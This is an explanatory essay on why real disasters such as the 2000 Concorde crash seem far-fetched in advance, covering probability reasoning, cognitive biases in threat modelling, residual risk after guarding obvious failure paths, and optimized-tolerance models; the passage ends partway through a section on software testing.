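# Why disasters look far-fetched before they happen, and how threat models should judge plausibility

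## What it means to call a disaster contrived

A scenario is a described sequence of events that leads to a harmful outcome. People call a scenario contrived when it seems to need many specific conditions to line up, as if someone had built it to reach its ending. This judgment matters to engineers, regulators, security teams and, more recently, people who assess the risks of artificial intelligence, because they must choose which imagined disasters deserve time and money. But many real disasters would also have seemed contrived if someone had described them beforehand. One example is the loss of an Air France Concorde in July 2000. Investigators documented both the flight's last minutes and the smaller incidents of the preceding decades.

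### The Concorde crash and its precedents

On 25 July 2000, a Continental Airlines DC-10 taking off from Charles de Gaulle, near Paris, dropped a strip of titanium alloy about 44 centimetres long and three wide from an engine cowl. Five minutes later, a Concorde bound for New York ran over the strip at around 300 kilometres an hour, past the speed at which a crew commits to taking off. The strip cut a tyre on the left landing gear, and a large piece of rubber hit the underside of the wing. Part of fuel tank 5 tore away, and the leaking fuel caught fire almost at once. Both left-hand engines lost thrust, the landing gear would not retract, and the aircraft could not climb or gain speed. Less than a minute and a half after the tyre failed, it crashed onto a hotel in Gonesse, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. This account comes from *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte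 d’Oie in Gonesse (95)* (2002), the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau.

The details make the sequence look even stranger. When engineers at a Goodyear test centre rolled loaded Concorde tyres over similar strips, a strip in one position went flat, while one that stayed on its edge cut through the tyre. The piece of tank that investigators found on the runway had burst outwards and bore no mark of an impact before it tore away. BEA concluded that the rubber had dented a different part of the tank, displacing fuel that pushed out a thin panel nearby. The effect needs a nearly full tank, since an air space close to the impact would disturb it. The test equipment could not fire rubber hard enough to reproduce the rupture. The source of ignition also remained in dispute. British investigators thought an electrical arc in the landing-gear bay was the most probable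 source, while BEA also considered the hot parts of the engine a possibility. The two sides agreed on the fundamental causes, as Learmount reported in *AAIB disputes procedures in French crash investigation*.

If an engineer had described this sequence at a safety meeting in 1999, colleagues could easily have objected. They would have asked why the part should fall on that runway, minutes ahead of that aircraft, and come to rest on its edge, and why a panel should burst when nothing had hit it. They probably would not have funded a remedy.

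Yet the same colleagues knew, or could have looked up, much of Concorde's history of tyre failures. BEA counted 57 burst or deflated tyres between the aircraft's entry into service and the crash, nineteen of them due to foreign objects. Twelve of the events damaged the wings or tanks, and in six of those something penetrated a tank. None of the 57 ruptured a tank, started a fire or caused a significant loss of power on two engines at once.

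The worst of the six happened at Washington on 14 June 1979. According to BEA's *Incident to the Concorde registered F-BVFC*, one tyre had lost its pressure before the take-off run and broke up from running flat, and then its neighbour failed. Debris punctured three tanks, fuel leaked at four kilograms a second, and the crew landed safely 24 minutes later. The Independent, citing American safety records, reported that two tyres disintegrated under a British Airways Concorde in New York in August 1981 and left a hole of about 2.5 centimetres in a wing tank. BEA's list shows that one of those tyres was in the same position as the tyre that the strip cut in 2000, and that the punctured tank was tank 5.

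The 1979 incident led the manufacturer, Aérospatiale, to study what a burst tyre could do. It found the risk higher, in both probability and consequence, than certification had assumed. It examined damage to the engines, their housings and the tanks that feed them, as well as the risk of fire. It judged the fire risk limited, mainly because the holes would be small and the leaks slow, but noted that fuel might collect in the landing-gear bay, where the electrical circuits could ignite it. Stronger wheels and tyres followed, along with a warning system for under-inflated tyres and an inspection before every take-off. After these studies, and trials in 1980 of how direct penetration would affect the structure, those responsible for the aircraft decided that the underside of the wing needed no protection.

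### The claim

Aérospatiale's study would now be called a threat model, an explicit account of what could cause harm, by which steps, under which conditions, and which barriers stand in the way. A barrier can be a device, a rule or a check by a person. Concorde's reinforced tyres were barriers, and so were the runway inspections at Charles de Gaulle. The airport's rules called for three inspections a day and staff averaged two, though even three would probably have missed a strip that had been on the runway for five minutes.

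Residual risk is the risk that remains once safety measures are in place. From 1976 to 1981, Concordes had thirteen tyre events on take-off in about 24,000 flights. From 1995 until the crash, they had one in about 17,000 flights, roughly a ninefold fall in the rate. BEA warned that the counts were too small to give more than a general impression, but took the fall as evidence that the measures had worked. The strip that damaged the tyre in the crash was part of the residual risk.

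Cases like this suggest that people guard against the kinds of failure they can readily foresee, so the disasters that still happen tend to come about in ways that seemed too unlikely to guard against. Two strands of safety research are broadly consistent with this. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that people build many layers of defence because failure would have severe consequences, and that a single fault is then no longer enough for a catastrophe. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, start from a premise inspired by the work of René Amalberti, that once a system becomes very safe, its few accidents have little in common. The Norwegian railways, which they study, had 23 fatal train accidents in the fifty years to 2011, and two of these account for 46 of the 81 deaths. So few accidents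 give little idea of how the next one will happen, and they can hardly confirm the premise either.

Concorde fits the claim up to a point. Engineers had guarded against the known danger of pieces of tyre puncturing a fuel tank, and after the post-1979 changes only secondary debris, such as parts of a landing-gear door, did so. The aircraft was lost to a kind of rupture that Aérospatiale's study had not allowed for. But the events leading to that rupture began with a burst tyre, one of Concorde's most familiar failures. Even in the five years of service before the crash, Concorde had destroyed or deflated tyres about thirty times as often per flight as the Airbus A340, though the comparison probably favours the Airbus. Concorde is also a single case, chosen because it is striking, so it cannot establish a tendency.

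### Four things the word can mean

Three weeks after the Concorde crash, BEA wrote in a joint recommendation with its British counterpart that the destruction of a tyre was "not an improbable event" on the aircraft. BEA's final report called the accident "not predictable", even with a deep analysis of everything that had happened in service. These descriptions sound incompatible but can both be right, because "contrived" and similar words cover at least four different complaints.

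Calling a disaster contrived can simply mean that it seems improbable. Nobody had a figure for the probability of the full Concorde sequence, and the fleet had flown too little to provide a good one, with about 84,000 flights by July 2000 compared with nearly 3.5 million for the Airbus A300. Certification put the rate of double tyre bursts at less than one in ten million flying hours, but after the Washington incident Aérospatiale revised it to between one in ten million and one in a hundred thousand. A scenario with a tiny estimated probability can still be simple. In a double burst, one tyre fails and causes the tyre next to it to fail.

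A scenario can also seem contrived because it needs many conditions to hold together, which logicians call a conjunction. The Concorde sequence needed many, but some were much more likely than others. Full tanks, hot engines and live cables in the landing-gear bay were normal for a heavily fuelled departure. The chance conditions were mainly the presence of the strip, the way it lay, and the spot where the rubber struck. The number of conditions is therefore a poor guide to a scenario's probability without knowing how often each one holds and whether some make others more likely.

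Unfamiliarity is different from rarity, and it depends on who is hearing the scenario. A burst tyre was rare on any one flight but familiar to everyone who worked on the aircraft. Nobody had seen a tank rupture outward in this way on a civil aircraft, although military specialists already had methods for calculating the pressure surge when a projectile enters a full tank. The crew's situation was also unfamiliar, because neither certification nor training covered the failure of two engines during the take-off run.

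Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, separates two of these complaints. A "perfect storm" represents aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance among known factors, and a "black swan" represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough. The Concorde accident involved both. Better records of runway debris would have improved estimates of how likely the aircraft was to hit a strip, but learning how a full tank behaves when heavy rubber hits it would have required a different experiment from the 1980 trials. Paté-Cornell also objects that people in industry and government have used both terms as excuses to wait for an accident before managing the risk.

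A disaster can also seem contrived because each element appears to be in the story only because the ending needs it. This impression comes more from how the story is told than from the events. The Concorde crash does not look designed when it is summarised as "a burst tyre holes a fuel tank and the fuel burns". Short accounts add to the impression by omitting details that made little or no difference, so what remains fits together suspiciously well. A week before the crash, mechanics had left a spacer out of the landing gear whose tyre later burst, and on the day the aircraft was about a ton over its maximum take-off weight. Short accounts omit both details because BEA, the French accident investigator, found that the missing spacer contributed nothing and the extra weight had a negligible effect.

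### Before the disaster and after it

Much of the confusion about far-fetched disasters comes from mixing up the probability that a particular scenario will happen with the probability that, given a disaster has happened, that scenario caused it.

Suppose a well-protected fleet makes ten million flights and loses fifty aircraft. Ten are lost to the one obvious scenario, despite the barriers against it. The other forty are lost to forty different obscure scenarios, one each. Before any particular flight, each obscure scenario has a one in ten million chance of happening, so it is right to call it far-fetched. But once an aircraft has crashed, the chance that some obscure scenario caused it is forty in fifty, or 80 per cent. The chance that the cause was one particular obscure scenario named in advance is still only one in fifty.

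So most of a fleet's disasters can be strange even though any particular strange scenario will probably never happen. The 80 per cent figure is a reason to expect surprises, and perhaps to spend money on barriers that work against many paths to disaster at once, such as a lining that seals a tank whatever has holed it. It is not a reason to consider any particular scenario more likely.

### Rival explanations

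Guarding is only one possible reason why real disasters look contrived, and the others would justify different habits in people who write threat models. Guarding may produce the look, as claimed, by closing the obvious paths, so that obscure ones make up more of what still goes wrong. Detail alone may also produce it, since any sequence of events becomes improbable when described finely enough. Layered defences could too, because a fault usually needs a coincidence to get past several barriers. In other cases, analysts considered the scenario and dismissed it as not credible, so its absence from the plans reflects their decision, not its rarity. Where there is an attacker, the path may be odd because the attacker looked for one that nobody was watching. Finally, hindsight distorts the comparison, since people who know an outcome tend to judge it more predictable than it was.

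## Why every detailed scenario is improbable

Detail alone would make disasters look far-fetched, even if nobody had ever guarded against anything. This follows from the conjunction rule of probability. Two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) note in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that the rule holds whether or not the two things are independent. The probability of both is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, or P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Each further detail multiplies the result by another factor no greater than one, so adding detail can lower a scenario's probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

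### Uneventful days

Suppose a flight lands safely, and someone writes down twenty facts about it, such as the runway it used, the pilot who flew the approach and whether the passenger in seat 14C slept. If each fact had an even chance given the ones before it, the whole description had a probability of about one in a million. Ten more such facts would bring it to about one in a billion, yet nobody would call the flight contrived. Nautilus' *Chasing Coincidences* gives a similar example from the mathematician Persi Diaconis. A person who reaches down in a meadow is certain to touch a blade of grass, even though touching any particular one of the millions there is very improbable.

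Investigators describe the last minutes of a lost aircraft in great detail, but nobody writes that way about flights that arrive safely. Readers therefore compare a detailed account of a disaster with a vague idea of a normal flight. A normal flight described in the same detail would look very improbable too.

A full account of an accident would have a tiny probability whether guarding had closed off the obvious routes to disaster or achieved nothing, so its improbability is not evidence for either. Evidence that guarding has filtered out the obvious routes has to come from comparing accidents at the same level of detail, for instance by checking whether the broad kinds of failure differ between well-guarded and poorly guarded systems.

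Detail is only part of the explanation. Most facts about the quiet flight could have been different without changing how it ended. The same is true of some facts about a disaster, but not all. The strip that the Concorde hit could have come from any aircraft, but in the tyre tests a strip that lay flat did no such damage. A fairer measure of how far-fetched a scenario is would be the probability of the broadest description that still leads to the harm. That description leaves out irrelevant details but keeps any coincidences the harm depends on.

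### Likely classes of unlikely events

The probability of a disaster rises with the number of ways it could happen, even though each condition added to a scenario makes that scenario less likely. If there are a thousand independent routes to a disaster, each with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given year, the chance that at least one occurs in a year is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 per cent. Over ten years it is about 63 per cent. Like the obscure scenarios in the fleet example, each route remains unlikely on its own, with about a one in a thousand chance over the decade.

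Lotteries show how quickly the number of ways an unlikely event can happen grows. In 2009 a Bulgarian lottery, which draws six numbers out of 49, repeated an earlier result. Any two draws have a one in 13,983,816 chance of matching, but as Scientific American's *Math Explains Likely Long Shots, Miracles and Winning the Lottery* explains, *n* draws contain *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could match. After about 4,400 draws, which takes some 42 years at two a week, a repeat somewhere in the lottery's history is as likely as not. Because the world has many lotteries, a repeat in at least one of them is even more likely.

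With a large enough sample, even outrageous things are likely to happen. Diaconis and the statistician Frederick Mosteller called this the law of truly large numbers. Singal (2004) repeats their illustration in *Coincidences*. If something has a one in a million chance of happening to a person on a given day, in a population of 250 million it happens about 250 times a day, or more than 90,000 times a year. People also remember notable events and forget ordinary ones, so coincidences seem more common than they are.

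The law does not make every odd story credible. Applying it requires counting the opportunities, and an event with a one in a million chance per flight is still very unlikely in a fleet that makes a hundred flights. It is also tempting to widen the class of events after the fact until any coincidence looks ordinary. "Loss of an aircraft" is a reasonable class because people cared about it before any particular loss, but "something as odd as this" has no definite size.

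### When detail makes a story more convincing

People often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a vague one, even when this violates the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman described a 31-year-old woman called Linda, who was outspoken and very bright, and had been deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second option, which cannot be more probable than the first. They called this error the conjunction fallacy.

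Their experiments on forecasts are closer to threat modelling. In April 1982 they asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people the following year. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent. Another group gave 3.1 per cent to an earthquake in California causing such a flood, although the first description includes every case covered by the second. Professional forecasters did no better. At a congress in Istanbul, one group gave a complete suspension of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 a probability of 0.14 per cent. Another group gave 0.47 per cent to a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could have read the shorter one as meaning "a suspension without an invasion".

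The extra detail made the scenario seem more likely because it supplied a cause. In another problem, 58 per cent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29 per cent when the man over 55 was a different, unrelated person. This may explain why some detailed scenarios sound realistic while others sound contrived. Details make a story easier to believe when they explain its ending, but not when they merely coincide with it, even if the two stories are equally probable.

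Tversky and Kahneman also warned that judging risk by scenarios makes outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more probable than equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Disasters in well-run systems are usually of the second kind.

Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce the error, so the experiments do not show how often it occurs in ordinary life. Wording also affects the results considerably. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 per cent did so. Some psychologists attribute part of this improvement to the ambiguity of words such as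 "probable", which can mean something like "believable" in everyday speech. Whatever the reason for the improvement, people who assess threats have good reason to ask "in how many of a thousand such systems would this happen?"

### When a long list of steps makes a story less convincing

Someone who has learned about the conjunction fallacy may make the opposite mistake and judge an outcome too improbable. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and put the chance at 2 per cent, close to the figure of about 1.6 per cent that six even chances would give. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, used the forecast as an example of what he named the "multiple-stage fallacy". The fallacy is to break an outcome into many steps, give each too low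 a probability, and multiply them into a figure close to zero.

Yudkowsky's main complaint, quoted in the reply *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people multiply the probabilities of stages without assuming, for each later stage, that all the earlier ones have already happened. For example, a candidate who has won the early contests is in a much stronger position than the candidate forecasters had in mind the previous summer. Anyone who judges every stage as if the candidate were still in that earlier position counts the same doubts several times.

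People are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If a scenario has ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 60 per cent. An assessor who never goes above 80 per cent for a single step will arrive at 11 per cent. This caution has a basis in research on overconfidence. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people who gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right were right only 73 per cent of the time. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, suggests that readers who know such research are especially easy to mislead with a long list of steps. But some steps really are close to certain. If an airliner is taking off, for example, its engines are almost certainly hot.

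Critics of the term "multiple-stage fallacy" point out that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and that there is hardly any other way to estimate the probability of a long chain. The name makes it easy to confuse the method with mistakes in using it. Someone defending a speculative argument with many premises, such as an argument about AI catastrophe, could dismiss any attempt to multiply their probabilities as a fallacy. This objection seems right. The charge is justified only when it identifies a specific error, such as a step whose probability ignores the earlier steps, or a step that the outcome does not require. Silver's forecast is also weak evidence by itself, since events with a 2 per cent chance do happen one time in fifty, and Yudkowsky conceded that it was too late to register a disagreement in advance.

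The same trick works in reverse, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* observes. A person can make a disaster seem likely by listing many separate ways it could happen and giving each a modest probability. A hundred independent routes at 1 per cent each give a 63 per cent chance that at least one occurs. If the true probability of each is 0.1 per cent, the chance is under 10 per cent. Few people can reliably tell a 1 per cent probability from a 0.1 per cent one.

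### Scenarios that nobody listed

Any list of routes to disaster will be incomplete, so an assessor must leave some probability for the missing routes. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment on how well people do this. They used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure, in this case a car that would not start, into its possible causes. The full tree had six branches for specificCauses (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

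Some participants saw a tree from which the researchers had removed three of the six main branches. The missing causes were still possible, so their share should have moved to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues report how much of it moved, and the last column below follows from their figures.

| Participants and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | "Other", if all the missing share had moved | Part of the missing share that moved |
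|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

People assigned the rest of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The mechanics had about fifteen years of experience on average, and the researchers judged them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. In the figures, the mechanics did a little better than that, moving a larger part of the missing share than the students did, though there were only 29 mechanics across the two versions. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

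One explanation is that participants forgot the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested it alongside two others, ambiguity and credibility. Participants may have been unsure where a cause belonged and put some of the missing ones under a remaining branch. They may also have trusted whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes, which is often sensible but dangerous when something was overlooked.

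Support theory, which Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains the same pattern more generally. In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. A description's support is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s is support. Splitting a description into parts tends to increase its total support, because each part brings to mind reasons that the general label did not. In the car experiment, students gave a total of 46.8 per cent to starting, ignition, mischief and "other" when these were listed separately, and 14.0 per cent when one label covered them all.

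In a risk assessment, a vivid scenario is therefore likely to get too much weight compared with all the possibilities nobody has named. Dividing those possibilities into more categories only partly corrects this, because the total probability people assign to them tends to keep rising as categories are added, whether or not the increase is justified.

### The least unlikely way

Far-fetched scenarios can still differ in probability, and large-deviations theory, a branch of mathematics that studies rare events, gives a way to rank them. Its central principle is that when a very rare event can happen in several ways, nearly all of its probability comes from the most likely one. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) expresses this by assigning each possible outcome a number. An outcome's probability falls exponentially as its number rises, so among the outcomes that count as the event,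 the one with the lowest number accounts for nearly all of the event's probability.

The probability of getting at least 80 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin is about one in 1.8 billion. If that happens, there is about a 76 per cent chance that there were exactly 80 heads, a 19 per cent chance of 81 and a 4 per cent chance of 82, which leaves about 1 per cent for everything from 83 to 100. Higher counts are less likely because fewer sequences of flips produce them. There are 20/81 as many ways to arrange 81 heads as to arrange 80, so 81 heads are only about a quarter as likely, and the ratio keeps shrinking with each additional head.

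For a large number of coin flips *n*, the probability that a fraction *a* are heads falls roughly as e^(−*n*I(*a*)). For a fair coin, the rate function I(*a*) is ln 2 + *a* ln *a* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *a*), which is zero at one half, about 0.19 at 80 per cent heads and about 0.37 at 90 per cent. Because *n* multiplies I(*a*) in the exponent, even small differences in I(*a*) greatly change the probability when *n* is large. In 100 flips, exactly 80 heads is about 31 million times as likely as exactly 90.

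The theory also describes what else is probably true once a rare event has occurred. *An introduction to large deviations for random graphs* (2016) considers a long series of *n* fair coin flips in which at least two-thirds come up heads. Such a series very probably contains about 4*n*/9 pairs of consecutive heads, compared with about *n*/4 in a normal series. A coin with a two-thirds chance of heads would normally produce the same number, because four-ninths is two-thirds squared. So the extra heads are probably spread throughout the series instead of concentrated in one enormous run, and the series otherwise looks as ordinary as it can.

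A scenario deserves more attention when it needs few rare conditions to reach the harm and everything else in it is normal. If one route needs a single one-in-10,000 coincidence and another needs two independent one-in-1,000 coincidences, the first is a hundred times as likely, though both may sound absurd. When a scenario seems contrived, it is also worth checking whether a simpler sequence leads to the same harm. If one does, the objection applies only to the version described.

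The number of routes still matters. Five hundred separate routes that each need two coincidences would together be five times as likely as the single route that needs one. The principle is exact only in the limit as events become rarer, and real systems may have many obscure routes of similar probability.

The coin example also assumes the coin is fair. Suppose one coin in a million is biased to land heads 80 per cent of the time. Someone who picks a coin at random and gets at least 80 heads is then about a thousand times as likely to be holding a biased coin as a fair one, so the assumption is probably wrong. John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power whom Slovic and colleagues quote, made a similar argument in 1976 about reactor accidents with calculated probabilities as low as one in a billion per year. He thought a serious error in the safety analysis was so much more likely than the accident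 itself that the calculated probability was meaningless.

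## How guarding the obvious paths leaves the obscure ones

Detail makes any disaster look improbable, whether or not anyone tried to prevent it. Guarding, by contrast, changes the mix of causes behind the disasters that still happen. Simple arithmetic shows how large that change can be and how easily it disappears.

### One obvious path and 2,000 obscure ones

Suppose a chemical plant has one obvious path to disaster, which would cause a disaster every ten years on average if nobody guarded against it. It also has 2,000 obscure paths. Each would cause a disaster every million years on average, so together they would cause one every 500 years. Engineers put a barrier on the obvious path and leave the others alone.

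| Share of obvious-path disasters that the barrier stops | Obvious path, disasters a year | All obscure paths, disasters a year | Average time between disasters | Share of disasters from obscure paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.002 | 10 years | 2% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.002 | 83 years | 17% |
| 98% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 250 years | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 476 years | 95% |

Without a barrier, the obvious path causes about 98 per cent of disasters. A barrier that stops 90 per cent of them makes the plant more than eight times safer, but the obvious path still causes about 83 per cent of the disasters that remain. Obscure paths cause most of the remaining disasters only when the barrier is very good. If it stops 99.9 per cent of disasters on the obvious path, obscure paths cause about 95 per cent of those that remain.

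The obscure paths are no more dangerous than before, since they cause 0.002 disasters a year in every row of the table. Their share grows only because most of the other disasters have stopped. Each obscure path causes only about one disaster in 2,100, while the obvious path causes nearly 5 per cent of disasters, which makes it a hundred times as likely a cause as any one of them. The obvious path is therefore still the best single guess for the cause of the next disaster, although that guess will probably be wrong.

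Equivalently, a barrier that stops a fraction *g* of the obvious disasters multiplies the odds that a disaster took an obscure path by 1/(1 − *g*). Here the odds start at 1 to 50. A 90 per cent barrier multiplies them by ten, making them 1 to 5, and a 99.9 per cent barrier multiplies them by a thousand, making them 20 to 1.

Nobody could observe this at a single plant that averages one disaster every 476 years. But a thousand such plants would together have about two disasters a year, nearly all of which would look strange. People who hear about disasters in the news are in effect watching all thousand plants.

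The number of obscure paths matters as much as the quality of the barrier. If there were 20 obscure paths instead of 2,000, the obvious path would still cause about 83 per cent of disasters, even with the 99.9 per cent barrier in place.

### Dividing a safety budget

Real planners usually know of several paths and have limited money. Suppose path *i* would cause λᵢ disasters a year if nothing were spent on guarding it, and spending *x*ᵢ reduces that rate to λᵢ·e^(−*k*·*x*ᵢ), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. Each additional unit of money then removes the same fraction of the remaining rate. The planner wants to minimize the sum of these rates within a budget *B*.

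Spending a little more money on a path lowers its rate by *k* times its current rate per unit spent, so the money does the most good on the path with the highest rate. A planner who always spends the next pound there will bring the worst path down to the second worst, then lower those two together until they reach the third, and so on until the money runs out. Every path that has received money then has the same residual rate, *r*, and any known path that started below *r* has received nothing.

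Calculus gives the same answer. The last unit of money must save the same amount, *k*·λᵢ·e^(−*k*·*x*ᵢ), on every funded path, since otherwise moving money between paths would help. So *x*ᵢ = (1/*k*)·ln(λᵢ/*r*). If *m* paths receive money, *r* is the geometric mean of their original rates multiplied by e^(−*k*·*B*/*m*).

Suppose that each million pounds spent guarding a path makes disasters from it ten times rarer, and that planners know of three paths, which if unguarded would cause a disaster once every 10, 100 and 1,000 years. With six million pounds, the best split is three million on the first, two million on the second and one million on the third. Each path then causes a disaster once every 10,000 years, so the next disaster is equally likely to come from any of the three, however obvious each was at the start.

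Suppose there was also a fourth path that nobody had listed, with a rate of once in 1,000 years. It would have caused less than 1 per cent of disasters before any spending, but it causes about 77 per cent afterwards. In this model, a path can stay above *r* only if planners missed it or underestimated its rate. If the true rate of a funded path is ten times what they thought, it ends up at ten times *r*.

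This result assumes that money is equally effective on every path and that all disasters are equally bad. If money has only half the effect on one path, the best split leaves that path with twice the residual rate of the others. If disasters on that path do a tenth of the harm, the best split leaves it with ten times the rate. A well-known danger can therefore remain the most likely cause of disaster, even under good management, because it is expensive to reduce or does little harm each time.

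### Why the largest losses come from rare events

Spending can also reduce the damage an event does rather than its likelihood. A forester who cannot prevent lightning can still cut firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* uses an imaginary forest of this kind to study systems that designers or natural selection have tuned to perform well despite a particular hazard. The title is their term for the result.

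Their forest is a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which is empty or holds a tree. Sparks land more often in some places than in others, and a spark that hits a tree burns it and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average fraction of sites that still hold trees after a spark. If the trees are placed at random, denser planting raises the yield only up to a critical density. Beyond that, many of the trees form one connected mass that a single spark can burn.

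Carlson and Doyle then added trees one at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield. This produced a dense forest with a yield above 0.9, in which firebreaks separated compact patches of trees. In tuned forests, most of the firebreaks are where sparks are common, so the patches are small there and large where sparks are rare.

A simpler model, from Manning, Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, shows why. It divides the possible fires into categories. Category *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and receives an amount *r*ᵢ of a fixed stock of firebreaks. In a forest shaped like a long strip, twice as many firebreaks make each fire half as large, so the loss is proportional to 1/*r*ᵢ and the expected loss is the sum of *p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ over all categories. Adding a little to *r*ᵢ reduces the expected loss by *p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ² per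 unit added. As with the safety budget, the best plan makes this reduction equal in every category, which requires *r*ᵢ to be proportional to √*p*ᵢ. The loss from a fire is then proportional to 1/√*p*ᵢ, so the rarest fires are the largest.

In a forest with *d* dimensions, the loss is proportional to *p*ᵢ^(−*d*/(*d*+1)). For a two-dimensional forest the exponent is −2/3, so as fires become rarer, losses grow even faster than they do in a strip.

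The forester in this model knew the probability of every spark and made no mistakes. The largest fires still start where fire seemed least likely, because protecting those places would have left others more exposed. In the safety budget, by contrast, an event could stand out in this way only if someone had missed it.

Common events can still account for most of the damage. Suppose sparks are 100 times as common in one strip of forest as in another. If the first strip gets ten times as many firebreaks and its fires are a tenth of the size, its expected loss is still ten times as high. The rarely hit strips would lose more in total only if there were more than ten of them. Moving firebreaks to the rarely hit strip because its fires are larger would increase the average loss.

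Manning and colleagues call tuned systems "robust, yet fragile". These systems cope well with common disturbances but may fail badly after rare disturbances or design flaws, even small ones. In Carlson and Doyle's forest, one tree growing in a firebreak lets a fire spread into the next patch. If the designer expected sparks to cluster in one area but they land evenly across the forest, most hit the large patches, and large fires become more frequent than small ones. A forest with randomly placed trees has a much lower yield at the same density, but these small changes hardly affect it.

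The forester who owned the fragile forest had calculated and accepted the risk of a large fire in a quiet corner, but had not considered that a fire could cross a faulty firebreak. An investigator who saw only the burnt ground might call both disasters far-fetched, although only the second was a risk the analysis had missed.

Carlson and Doyle warned that their forest model does not realistically represent any specific system. Its fire sizes follow a power law, meaning that frequency falls as a fixed power of size, which makes very large fires much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Many real losses seem to follow power laws too, but this is weak evidence that tuning caused them, because other mechanisms produce similar patterns. Marković and Gros (2013) review several in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, including self-organized criticality, in which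 a system drifts towards a critical point without any design. They add that limited data make it hard to distinguish a power law from similar curves.

The details of a model can strongly affect how well it fits wildfire data. Manning and colleagues compare two versions of highly optimized tolerance. For a two-dimensional forest, one version predicts that the probability of a fire of at least size *s* falls as *s*^(−3/2), and the other predicts *s*^(−1/2). Only the second agrees well with wildfire records.

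### Paying to avoid ruinous losses

The forester in these models cares only about the average yield, and so treats one fire that burns the whole forest as no worse than ten fires that each burn a tenth of it, though few owners would agree. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) argue that maximising the average is a poor goal even when the firebreaks are perfect and the sparks land as expected, because it makes disastrous fires too common. They compare this to a gambler who always maximises the total return and is certain to go bankrupt eventually.

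Their alternative gives extra weight to large losses. If a fire burns a fraction *s* of the forest, they value the outcome at (1 − *s*)^α/α. With α = 1, this is the same as maximising the average yield. Lower values of α make large fires count for more, and when α is below zero, losing the entire forest counts as infinitely bad. The designer then arranges the same total amount of firebreak so that the largest patches are considerably smaller.

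On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield was 0.904 with α = 1, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. The most cautious design (α = −5) reduced the average yield by less than 2 per cent and eliminated fires that burn everything. Large losses from rare events therefore result partly from the goal the designer chose.

Newman and colleagues also conjectured that smaller patches would help against surprises, since a gap in a firebreak would then join two smaller patches. They noted that caution could require a considerably larger sacrifice in other models, so the figure of 2 per cent is a poor guide to what protecting a real railway or power grid would require.

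### What software testing leaves behind

These ideas can be checked against software records, because programmers guard against failures by finding and removing bugs. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, tried to explain why large programs improve so slowly under testing. Bishop and Bloomfield had published a similar result in 1996, under less general assumptions.

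Suppose a bug causes a failure in a fraction ε of random tests, and programmers fix every bug they find. The probability that the bug survives *t* tests is e^(−ε*t*), so its expected contribution to the program's failure rate after *t* tests is ε·e^(−ε*t*). Common bugs contribute little by then because programmers have almost certainly found and fixed them, and very rare bugs contribute little because they hardly ever cause a failure. The contribution is largest when ε = 1/*t*, so after 10,000 tests, the bugs that contribute most are those that cause a failure about once in 10,000 tests.

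One bug contributes at most 1/(e·*t*) to the expected failure rate, where e is about 2.718, so a program that started with *N* bugs has an expected failure rate of at most *N*/(e·*t*). With a single bug, the rate soon falls far below this limit, because e^(−ε*t*) shrinks exponentially. A large program can stay close to a curve proportional to 1/*t* if it has bugs of every degree of rarity. As testers remove the common ones, slightly rarer ones become the main source of failures.

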